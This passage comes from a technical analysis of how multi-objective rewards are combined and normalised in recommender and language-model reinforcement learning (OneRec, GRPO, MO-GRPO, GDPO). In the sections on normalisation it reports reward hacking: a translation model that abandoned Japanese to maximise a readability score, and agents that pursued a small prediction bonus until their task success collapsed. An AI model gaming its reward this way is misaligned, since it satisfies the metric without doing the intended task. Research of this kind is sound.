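Without selection, OneRec's generator gained views but lost likes, follows and comments on both apps, even though its training reward counted such interactions. The OneRec team's conclusion that the system balances its objectives without a seesaw, where improving one objective worsens another, is therefore true only of the version with selection.

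When the team increased the number of generated videos from 8 to 512, the predicted chance of a like rose by 53% and that of a comment by 131%, while predicted view-through rose by less than 1%. Selection probably helps interactions most because they are rare. Nearly any video is good enough to view, but a larger set is more likely to include one that a particular person will comment on.

### A trade-off that is the same for everyone

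The *OneRec Technical Report* presents the P-Score as a personalised fusion, which adjusts the score to each user without making the experience worse for others. The loss doesn't support this description. To find the value of *p* that minimises it for user and video *x*, set the derivative of the expected loss to zero:

Σₖ *w*ₖ ( −*P*(*y*ₖ = 1 | *x*)/*p* + (1 − *P*(*y*ₖ = 1 | *x*))/(1 − *p*) ) = 0

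Solving for *p* gives

*p* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *P*(*y*ₖ = 1 | *x*) / Σₖ *w*ₖ

The combined reward is a weighted average of the predicted probabilities, with the same weights for every user. If a long view has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 4, raising the chance of a like by one percentage point increases the reward as much as raising the chance of a long view by four.

User features still matter because they change the probabilities. Someone who often presses like has higher like probabilities, so likes contribute more to their scores. But suppose one person opens the app to relax and another to find videos worth discussing. If the model predicts the same probabilities for both, it gives them the same ranking, although they might want different trade-offs. A real network won't fit the loss perfectly, so its scores can depart from the average, but the loss doesn't steer those departures towards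 the trade-off a particular user would prefer.

The P-Score comes from Pantheon, so the personalisation might come from the way Pantheon sets its weights. Cao and colleagues do adjust them, with a method called iterative Pareto policy optimisation:

1. Keep a base model as the benchmark, and train a second model with slightly different weights.
2. Compare how well the two models' scores rank items for each objective.
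3. If the second model is better on every objective, make it the new base.
4. Otherwise, find the objective with the largest gap, raise its weight by 0.1 divided by the number of objectives, and continue.

The weights therefore change between rounds of training but are the same for every user. The paper describes the method in reinforcement learning terms, but its policy is this fixed rule. The rule's main strength is that it requires improvement on every objective, which prevents the team from accepting a model that gains clicks at the expense of follows. However, it measures improvement by accuracy on logged behaviour, which may not match what happens when the new model chooses the streams.

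Pantheon improved on the old formula. The figures below are the chance that, for the same user, a score ranks an item that got the given response above one that didn't. Random ranking would give 50%.

| Response | Separate prediction for each response | Old formula | Network using the predictions | Network using hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 66.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Like | 74.7% | 68.3% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
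| Long view | 69.6% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Click | 64.2% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 63.8% |

The first column shows what the ranking model achieves when each response has its own score. Every combined score does worse, because a single ordering can't rank streams both by how likely they are to earn a follow and by how likely they are to earn a click. Pantheon recovered part of this loss. Its network achieved most of the gain using the ranking model's final predictions, and giving it the more detailed hidden states added less.

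It would be useful to compare the network with a plain sum of the same predictions, using Pantheon's own weights, but this comparison is missing. The formula for *p* implies that such a sum would be ideal if the predictions were accurate. The benefit would come from better weights if the sum did as well as the network, and from the network correcting errors in the predictions if the sum did worse.

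In live tests in four parts of the live-streaming service, Pantheon raised the number of users who clicked by 0.5% to 1.7% and follows by 0.2% to 2.6%. In the part with the largest gain in clicking users, the number of streams shown also rose by 1.9%, which may account for some of that gain. Pantheon is a conventional ranking model, so the tests evaluated the fused score as a way to rank items, not as a reward for training a generator.

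### A reward model, user feedback or both

OneRec-V2's duration-aware reward depends on watch time and explicit dislikes, so it leaves out most objectives. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares it with the fused reward model and with a hybrid of the two. All three groups used the new architecture, and the figures are changes relative to the first OneRec.

| Metric | Kuaishou, reward model | Kuaishou, user feedback | Kuaishou, hybrid | Lite, reward model | Lite, user feedback | Lite, hybrid |
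|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Follows | +7.265% | +2.007% | +8.458% | +12.242% | +4.421% | +11.705% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

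The architecture contributes to every column, so only the differences between columns can be due to the reward. The fused reward model produced far more interactions, which is expected because its score counts them. User feedback did better on time in the app, the main metric and the result the team stresses, but only by 0.03 percentage points on one app and 0.05 on the other. Kuaishou normally treats changes of about 0.1% as significant. On these figures, the reward model's lead in comments is much clearer than user feedback's lead in time.

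The hybrid trains on two separate sets of examples instead of adding the two rewards together for each video. The reward model scores videos the policy has just generated, while the user-feedback reward scores videos people have already seen. The trade-off between the rewards therefore has no explicit weight and depends on how many examples come from each source and how large their advantages are.

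The team describes the hybrid's losses as minimal and its balance as better. That description fits the results for time in the app and most interactions, but not for watch time. On both apps, watch time was lower with the hybrid than with either reward alone. On Kuaishou Lite it also fell below the first OneRec's level, which shows that combining two rewards can lower a metric that each raises on its own.

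### Discounting viral content

Some of the platform's objectives have no matching user action. Without filters on its output, OneRec showed more videos from what Kuaishou calls viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-cut other people's material. Users watch these videos, so a reward based on user actions favours them.

The team sets a target share for such content and changes the reward when the share exceeds it:

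*r*′ = α*r* for viral content, and *r*′ = *r* for everything else

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a viral video with a P-Score of 0.8 counts as 0.4. It now loses to an original video with 0.5 but still beats one with 0.3, and good viral videos still rank above poor ones. A fixed penalty in the weighted sum would apply all the time, whereas this discount stops once the share is back on target, which brings it closer to a constraint.

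Exposure to viral content fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. Traditional pipelines handle such problems with separate filters at different stages, and the team argues that changing the reward is simpler and more consistent. The test supports this for a category that the platform can label reliably. It doesn't show whether the displaced views went to original creators or to similar videos that the classifier missed.

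### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights also don't adapt as training progresses, even though one objective may be easy to improve early on and another only later. *Taiji* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights at every training step. It fine-tunes a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters to read a user's profile and history, reason in text and describe the next purchase. An advertising ranker at Kuaishou uses an encoded version of this text as one of its inputs, so Taiji doesn't choose the adverts itself.

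Its reward has two components. The semantic reward is the similarity between the description and the item the user bought. The preference reward is the production ranker's estimate of the chance that the user clicks on the predicted item and then buys it. Tan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell when semantic similarity was the only reward, so adding a second component makes sense.

Taiji multiplies each reward's weight by exp(*ηI*/*μ*), where *η* and *μ* control the speed of the change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If *g*ₛ and *g*ₚ are the gradients for the semantic and preference rewards, then

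*I*ₛ = *g*ₛ · (*g*ₛ + *g*ₚ) and *I*ₚ = *g*ₚ · (*g*ₛ + *g*ₚ)

Li and colleagues explain that a reward gains weight when its gradient is large and agrees with the others, and loses weight when it conflicts with them. With only two rewards, however, the agreement term *g*ₛ · *g*ₚ appears in both indicators. After rescaling, only their difference matters:

*I*ₛ − *I*ₚ = |*g*ₛ|² − |*g*ₚ|²

The agreement cancels. The rule always shifts weight towards the reward with the larger gradient, whether or not the two conflict.

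A variant called POPO-light needs less computation because it avoids computing separate gradients. It weights each reward in proportion to the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean within the group. If the semantic reward has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the preference reward has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A reward that no longer distinguishes between rollouts therefore loses its influence, but the method also gives more weight to a reward that varies a lot because it is noisy.

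The test compares both versions with GRPO using fixed weights of 0.5 each.

| Measure | Fixed weights | POPO-light | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category correct | 21.8% | 23.5% | 24.3% |
| Narrow category correct | 2.7% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Title in first 100 results | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Predicted click and purchase | 0.3788% | 0.3802% | 0.3816% |

Both components improved, but the semantic one improved far more. The predicted purchase rate rose by only 0.7% in relative terms, and this rate comes from the same kind of prediction that Taiji trains on. The comparison includes only one set of fixed weights. Another set, such as 0.7 and 0.3, might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that the weights need to change during training.

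Li and colleagues give a theoretical argument against fixed weights, which can't reach every trade-off when the Pareto front is not convex. Take videos A and B from the first example and add a video D, with 38 seconds of expected watch time and a 2.5% chance of a like. Neither A nor B beats D on both measures, yet no fixed weights make D the best choice. But showing A to half of the users and B to the other half averages 40 seconds and 3%, which is better than D on both measures, so a recommender that can vary what it shows loses nothing by missing D.

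The dynamic weights have the same limit. According to the paper, once the weights settle, the policy minimises the loss weighted by their final values, so fixed weights with those values would have the same optimum. The paper also derives its rule from a search for the weights whose best policy has the lowest unweighted total loss, but equal weights already solve that problem exactly if training runs to convergence. The gain over equal weights must therefore come from the training process, such as faster learning within the single pass over the data, which is a more modest benefit than a better trade-off.

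In a week-long live test, Taiji raised advertising revenue by 3.30% overall and by 5.32% among users with short histories. The test covered the new model and the new ranking features together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

### Rewards for pages, items and stated needs

Objectives can also apply at different levels, such as the single item or the whole page. Ten good printers each deserve a high score, but together they make a poor page. *PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a page-level reward and an item-level reward, and uses their sum in PPO to fine-tune a pretrained language model, GPT-2 by default, that generates a whole list of products.

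Both reward models learn from the same constructed comparisons. For each user, the method builds a good list from highly rated products, with no category making up more than 40% of it. It then spoils the list in four ways, by using products the user disliked, swapping neighbouring products, filling the list from one category or bunching similar products together. The page-level model gives the whole list one score, while the item-level model scores each product and averages the results. The trade-off between relevance and variety comes from the rules used to build the lists.

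Wang and colleagues add the rewards because multiplying them would let a low score on one cancel a high score on the other. For some objectives, though, that may be desirable. For example, a sum lets an excellent set of products make up for a repetitive page, which some shops may not want.

On Amazon toys, removing one of PageLLM's two rewards lowered NDCG@100 by 15.2% or 17.8%, and removing both, which left only supervised training, lowered it by 22.3%. The paper is inconsistent about which reward's removal caused the larger drop, but whichever reward is added first, the second contributes more. As a share of the full method's score, the first adds 4.5 or 7.1 percentage points to supervised training, and the second adds another 17.8 or 15.2. In a week-long test on a shopping search engine with over 10 million users, PageLLM raised sales by 0.44% and the click-through rate by 0.14% over the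 existing system.

*FlexRec* (Pan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate. The prompt instructs a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters to maximise the user's interest, explore new topics or promote trending items. The model then ranks a fixed set of candidates and receives the reward that corresponds to that instruction.

FlexRec gives each position in the list its own reward, based on how the list's score would change if the item there swapped places with each item below it. Suppose the list is toner, ink and lamp, and only ink is relevant. With NDCG's position values of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, swapping toner with ink would raise the score by 0.37, and swapping toner with lamp would change nothing. Toner's reward is the negative of the average change, or −0.18. Swapping ink with lamp would lower the score by 0.13, so ink's reward is +0.13. A single reward for the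 whole list would have given both placements the same value. When a response is missing from the data, a second model predicts it and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Uncertain predictions have less effect on training.

On short-video data from Kuaishou, this approach raised NDCG@5 for user interest from 0.375 to 0.597, while GRPO with one reward per list reached only 0.391. Training on interest alone also improved the model's score on the new-topics task, but only from 0.706 to 0.733, compared with 0.720 for a conventional recommender. A model trained on all three objectives did well on each, so a single model can switch between objectives at serving time.

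The instruction selects an objective without setting weights between objectives, but the training labels still contain some weights. "Trend promotion", for example, balances popularity against personal relevance in a proportion that Pan and colleagues chose beforehand. Changing that proportion would require new labels and retraining.

### Setting the trade-off at serving time

OneRec's selection step runs at serving time but uses the same fused score as training, so changing its trade-off still requires retraining the reward model. Pinterest's home feed keeps the trade-off separate from the model that predicts user responses. A conventional ranking model predicts several responses for about 2,000 candidates per request, and a weighted sum of these predictions determines the order. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues,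 2026) adds a small model that chooses two of the weights for every request. One weight applies to saves and the other to related-Pin impressions, which occur when a user sees a Pin in the context of a similar one.

The method works as follows:

1. For 1.25% of requests, choose the two weights at random from seven values each, which gives 49 combinations.
2. From the results, train a model to predict two outcomes for each request and combination. *Q*_save is the chance of at least one save, and *Q*_related is the chance of at least one related-Pin impression.
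3. For each new request, use the combination with the highest value of α · *Q*_related + (1 − α) · *Q*_save.

Changing α changes the trade-off immediately, without retraining. The team used held-out random requests to estimate both outcomes for 25 values of α. They discarded every value that another beat on both outcomes, which left an approximate Pareto front, and tested three of the remaining values live for two weeks.

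| Change in the live test | α = 0.17 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | +2.26% | +1.35% | +0.66% |
| Related-Pin impressions | −0.21% | −0.04% | +0.30% |
| Successful sessions | −0.09% | −0.02% | +0.13% |

A session is successful if the user takes at least one important positive action. The trade-off moved in the expected direction, and the value with the smallest gain in saves did best on session success. A team that had committed to optimizing for saves during training would have needed another training run to find this out.

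Zhou and colleagues also tested whether choosing weights per request matters by giving every request the average of the weights their model had chosen. Saves fell by 0.24% with these fixed weights, but rose by 0.12% when the weights varied. The differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit comes from adapting the weights to each request rather than from better fixed weights.

This is closer to personalisation than the P-Score, though the main test still used the same α for everyone, so only the best way to reach a common goal varied. A second test let the goal differ between groups by giving different values of α to frequent savers, casual users and everyone else. For the last group, the offline estimate for the balanced setting was a 3.12% rise in saves, but saves fell by 1.42% in the live test. The reported correlation between the offline and live results for that group is still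 0.93, because correlation measures whether results rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. That figure is also based on only three settings.

A generator that builds a list one item at a time can adjust the trade-off within the list. Moor, Carterette and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, do this at Spotify for lists that must meet a target, such as a minimum number of tracks with some attribute. At each position, the decoder picks the item with the highest value of

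relevance + λ · *b*

where *b* is the item's contribution to the target. After each pick, it multiplies λ by exp(−*η*(*b* − *R*/*K*)), where *R* is the target, *K* is the length of the list and *η* sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose a playlist of ten tracks needs four by artists new to the listener, so *R*/*K* is 0.4. With *η* at 1, each familiar artist multiplies λ by 1.49 and each new one multiplies it by 0.55. New artists become more attractive while the list is behind schedule and less attractive once it is ahead. If the finished list has exactly four, λ returns to its starting value. A fixed weight would add the same bonus throughout, even for a listener whose most relevant tracks already include plenty of new artists. Moor and colleagues report that the additional objectives improved by 1.8% in their tests, with no loss of user satisfaction and without retraining the generator.

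In that formulation, each item is a single token. With semantic IDs, an item's contribution is known only once its last code is chosen, so a decoder has to score complete candidates or estimate the value of partial IDs. Reward-guided decoding does the latter, adding a predicted reward to the generator's score as it chooses each code. This allows objectives such as likes, which depend on the user as well as the item. However, it requires a reward model that can score partial IDs, and it runs that model many more times than OneRec's selection step does.

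All of these methods let a team change its priorities in hours instead of waiting for a training run, and reverse a bad choice just as quickly. But no serving-time weight can promote a video that the generator never proposes, and generating more candidates takes more computation on every request. The weights fixed in training therefore matter most when the system can generate only a few candidates.

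## How normalisation collapses a multi-objective reward

GRPO standardises the combined reward within each group, so an objective's influence on training depends on how much its reward varies there, as well as on the weight meant to control it. Adding rewards before standardising them can cause both objective domination, where one reward determines nearly all of the advantage, and reward-signal collapse, where different combinations of rewards produce the same advantage.

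Recent papers often shorten reward-signal collapse to "reward collapse". In 2023, researchers used that phrase for a different problem, in which a reward model trained on rankings gives every prompt the same spread of scores, whether the prompt has one right answer or many good ones.

### Clicks and watch time in one group

Suppose an app plays videos automatically, so people can watch without clicking. The policy samples four videos for one user, and the reward is clicks plus seconds watched.

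| Video | Clicks | Seconds watched | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from watch time alone | Decoupled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.16 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| D | 1 | 15 | −0.69 | −0.70 | 0.30 |

The clicks barely change the sum. Only A and D got clicks, yet training makes both less likely. The outcome depends on the unit of time. If the app recorded minutes instead of seconds, the same videos would get 0.39, −1.57, 0 and 1.18, and D would rank highest instead of C.

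Decoupled normalisation standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The clicks become 1, −1, −1 and 1, and adding the standardised watch times gives the last column. The advantages are now the same whether watch time is measured in seconds or minutes.

A plain sum would give this result, apart from the overall scale, if each click had a weight of 43. That weight is the ratio of the standard deviations in this group, which are 21.5 seconds for watch time and 0.5 for clicks. Decoupled normalisation therefore changes the weights from group to group.

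This is convenient when nobody knows the right weights, but it overrides any exchange rate a team has deliberately chosen. Suppose a click is worth 43 seconds in this user's group, but only 20 seconds in the group of a second user whose watch times vary less. Training then favours giving up 40 seconds from the first user to gain a click, and giving up a click from the second user to gain 25 seconds. No fixed exchange rate would favour both changes, because together they leave the number of clicks unchanged and lose 15 seconds.

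### How strongly each reward affects the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analyse objective domination in *MO-GRPO*, which proposes decoupled normalisation as the remedy. They prove that the correlation between reward *i* and GRPO's advantage is

(σᵢ² + *X*ᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the sum, and *X*ᵢ is the reward's total covariance with the other rewards. The theorem assumes a very large group, but the formula also works for a small one if all the quantities come from that group. For uncorrelated rewards it reduces to σᵢ/σ. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. In the click example, they are −0.93 for clicks and almost exactly 1 for watch time.

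With decoupled normalisation, the correlation becomes

(1 + *Z*ᵢ) / √(*K* + *Y*)

where *K* is the number of rewards, *Z*ᵢ adds up reward *i*'s correlations with the others, and *Y* adds up *Z*ᵢ over all the rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Clicks and watch time conflict in the example, so both get only 0.19. No advantage can follow two opposing rewards closely.

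Ichihara and colleagues say that normalising each reward separately makes all the rewards contribute evenly, but with three or more rewards this is only true if their correlations are similar. Suppose watch time and completed plays have a correlation of 0.9, and likes are unrelated to both. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.87 with both watch time and completed plays, but only 0.46 with likes. Recommenders often have several measures of viewing, so a team that normalises each one separately still gives viewing extra weight.

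The paper's simplest test is a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses among 50 fixed actions. Each action has a hidden value, and three rewards measure it with noise that has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The middle reward also falls as the noisiest one rises. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while the decoupled method improved all three. The test favours decoupling because the dominant reward is mostly noise. It doesn't show what happens when the reward with the largest variance is also the most informative.

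In a more realistic test, Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more within groups than accuracy scores did. The figures below, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, show how often GPT-4o-mini judged each trained version's translations to be better than the original model's.

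| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. One output written in English scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO avoided this failure, and the judge also preferred it for both of the other models tested on Japanese. But giving the rewards equal influence didn't produce equal or even large gains. For a Qwen model, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Most of that preference must come from something neither reward measured.

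*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and by the length of the output. Removing the division by the standard deviation can't fix objective domination, because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change their correlation with any reward.

### Different rewards, the same advantage

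Standardising a sum also loses information when all the rewards are on the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) shows this with two rollouts and two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The paper calculates the standard deviation with *n* − 1 instead of *n*, so a standardised total that would be 1 under the formula above is 0.71.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | Without the division | Decoupled |
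|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

GRPO gives a rollout the same advantage whether it beats the other on one reward or on both. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that winning on both should produce a stronger update. GDPO achieves this in three steps:

1. For each reward *k*, calculate *A*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − mean of *r*ₖ in the group) / standard deviation of *r*ₖ in the group.
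2. Add them with weights, *A* = *w*₁*A*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ.
3. Subtract the mean of *A* over the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO's, except for the weights. The third, batch normalisation, stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. If all groups are the same size, subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, because *A* already averages zero in each group. The step then only scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so a group whose rewards agree still produces larger updates than a group whose rewards conflict. Without this step, some of the paper's training runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to designing molecules, also found the step important for stable training.

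Liu, Dong and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and find that GDPO's lead widens with more rollouts or more rewards. For two yes-or-no rewards, ignoring the order of the rollouts, the counts are:

| Rollouts | GRPO | Without the division | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

Skipping the division by the standard deviation does as well as decoupling for groups of two or three. Some of the extra distinctions that decoupling makes are also not useful. If four rollouts have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0 across two rewards, decoupling gives the best rollout an advantage of 2 when each reward occurred twice, but 2.31 when one occurred once and the other three times. The difference reflects only how common each reward was in the group.

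### What decoupling doesn't restore

*GDPO* also discusses three rollouts that each have a total of 1, because the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper expects decoupling to give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it doesn't:

- first reward, standardised: 0.71, 0.71, −1.41
- second reward, standardised: −0.71, −0.71, 1.41
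- sum: 0, 0, 0

The same happens in a group of any size if two yes-or-no rewards always add up to 1, because one is then the opposite of the other. Unequal weights break the tie, but they also do so under GRPO.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, states the general result more carefully. It proves that GRPO does not distinguish between rollouts with the same weighted total, and that the decoupled advantages of such rollouts are not "in general" equal. But a decoupled advantage is still a single weighted sum within its group, so rollouts with different rewards can still tie. In the click example, one click ties with 43 seconds.

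Ties aren't always a fault. A team that weights two objectives equally has chosen to let a gain in one make up for an equal loss in the other, so responses that differ only in this way should tie. GRPO does lose information, however, when it counts winning on both rewards for no more than winning on one. Decoupling restores some of that difference and rebalances the objectives, but it can't recover a trade-off lost when the rewards are summed.

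Normalising each reward separately does handle near-ties better than normalising their sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies noise. Suppose that, in a group of two rollouts, one scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, while the other scores 0 and 1.01. Their totals differ by only 0.01, yet GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, whereas normalising the rewards separately gives both an advantage of zero.

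### Results on tools, mathematics and code

The main tests of GDPO don't involve recommendation. In the first, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained language models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
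| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The paper takes the 0% as evidence that skipping the division makes training unstable. Objective domination is a simpler explanation, since the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, but when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct, the division scales up the remaining differences in format. *SAW* (2026) found that correctness levels off early on this task while format continues to change, so such groups are probably common. Putting both rewards on the same scale and then training without the division would help test this explanation.

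The mathematics test uses two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a difference in scale can't explain the results. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. For the smallest model, accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model's correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

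The gain on length is more consistent because decoupling penalises a rare violation very heavily, even though the weights are equal. Suppose one of 16 answers is too long and half are correct. Under decoupling, being too long lowers an answer's advantage by 4.1 before batch normalisation, while being wrong lowers it by 2. Under GRPO, each lowers it by 1.8 if the two rewards are uncorrelated.

On programming problems with two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than those trained with GRPO. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and was less often too long.

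Decoupling has also worked in image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a checklist for whether an image matches its prompt with a model of human preference. Both scores rose, by 10.5% and 3.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score.

### Gating an easy reward on a hard one

In the mathematics test, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, because the easy length reward was still the quickest way to earn points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

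Gating solves this by giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. Here, a short answer gets the length reward only if it is correct. The change is easiest to see in a group with one answer of each kind, using advantages before batch normalisation.

| Answer | GRPO | Decoupled | GRPO, gated | Decoupled, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 2.73 |
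| Correct but long | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| Wrong and long | −1.41 | −2.00 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

A lay summary of *GDPO* uses the two middle answers as an example of answers that GRPO fails to distinguish. In this group, decoupling also scores them equally, but gating separates them under either method.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, the results on AIME were:

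| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating improved accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, while decoupling alone added 2.9. Only combining gating with decoupling produced a model more accurate than the original. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects once the reward was gated.

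*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, is more critical of decoupling. It reports four attempts, none of which beat a single combined reward with gates. One crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all of the failures are evidence against the method. But the explanation for the first failure, in a run with five rewards, is plausible. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the advantage's correlation with correctness is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. The collection concludes that secondary rewards should be gated rather than given equal weight with correctness.

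A recommender could use the same idea against clickbait by counting a click only if the viewer stays for ten seconds. Gating a variety bonus on matching the logged item would work less well, because the bonus would also be zero when every rollout in a group misses, as often happens with logged rewards.

### How a tiny reward can take over

Dividing by the standard deviation can also do too much. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed it because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out how much. If the chance of success is *p* and the group is large, GRPO gives a small improvement in *p* a weight of

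1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

while Dr. GRPO's weight is always 1. GRPO's weight is 2 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when it is 1%. This could help a recommender learn rare successes, but it magnifies chance hits too.

The effect is worse when a small secondary reward is the only part of the reward that varies. Wang (2026) documents this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where language-model agents earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text-based simulation. At each step, they also predicted their next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. This bonus seemed harmless because it could add at most 0.1 over an episode.

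But when every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all of them. If the bonus has a coefficient λ and *s* is an attempt's total change in accuracy, the advantage is

λ(*s* − mean of *s*) / (λ · standard deviation of *s*) = (*s* − mean of *s*) / standard deviation of *s*

The coefficient λ cancels, so the bonus has the same influence whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. The reward also included a small penalty for invalid actions, so the cancellation is exact only when the bonus varies much more than the penalty.

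All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the ordinary division collapsed. In the household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100% while success fell to nearly zero, because the agents settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. This resembles the old "dark room" puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in the dark. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

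This is strong evidence about the cause, because Wang changed one thing at a time. But the agents took up to 50 steps, and the code standardised individual steps instead of whole attempts, which allowed much larger advantages than a recommender's group of 16 could produce. The algebra still applies to a recommender. If its reward combines a match with the log and a small variety bonus, groups with no match train it only on variety, and normalisation scales that signal up to full strength.

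Decoupling helps with this only if the coefficient is applied after standardisation, as one of GDPO's weights. If a team multiplies the bonus by 0.01 before standardising it, decoupled standardisation cancels the coefficient in every group, including those with successes. If 12% of groups contain a success and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, its typical advantage in a failed group after batch normalisation is about 0.3 instead of 1. But if every group in the batch fails, batch normalisation scales the bonus back up to full size.

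### Evidence from recommenders

Some recent recommenders still add their rewards before standardising. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) adds rewards for the final prediction, the intermediate reasoning and the format. When every prediction in a group is equally wrong, only the reasoning and format scores affect the update. *RRCM* (Li, Belligundu and colleagues, 2026) also combines its rewards first. It trains a pretrained language model to look up other users' histories or product details before naming an item. The reward depends on whether the right item is among the closest matches to the model's answer, at several cut-offs, and λ is subtracted if the answer has the wrong format. If none of 16 answers earns a ranking reward and one has the wrong format, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 for any positive λ, so λ doesn't control the penalty in such groups. This may do little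 harm, since a malformed answer is useless. Neither paper tests decoupling the rewards.

*SAGE* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind RecLLM-R1, is the most direct application of GDPO to recommendation. It trains the pretrained language model Qwen3-8B, which names items in ordinary text and recommends a slate (list) of six. For each objective, such as clicks or watch time, SAGE standardises a slate's reward within the group and multiplies it by a weight. It then adds the weighted rewards and standardises the sum over the batch. The printed equation misplaces a bracket and so sums only the weights, but the intended calculation is clear from the text.

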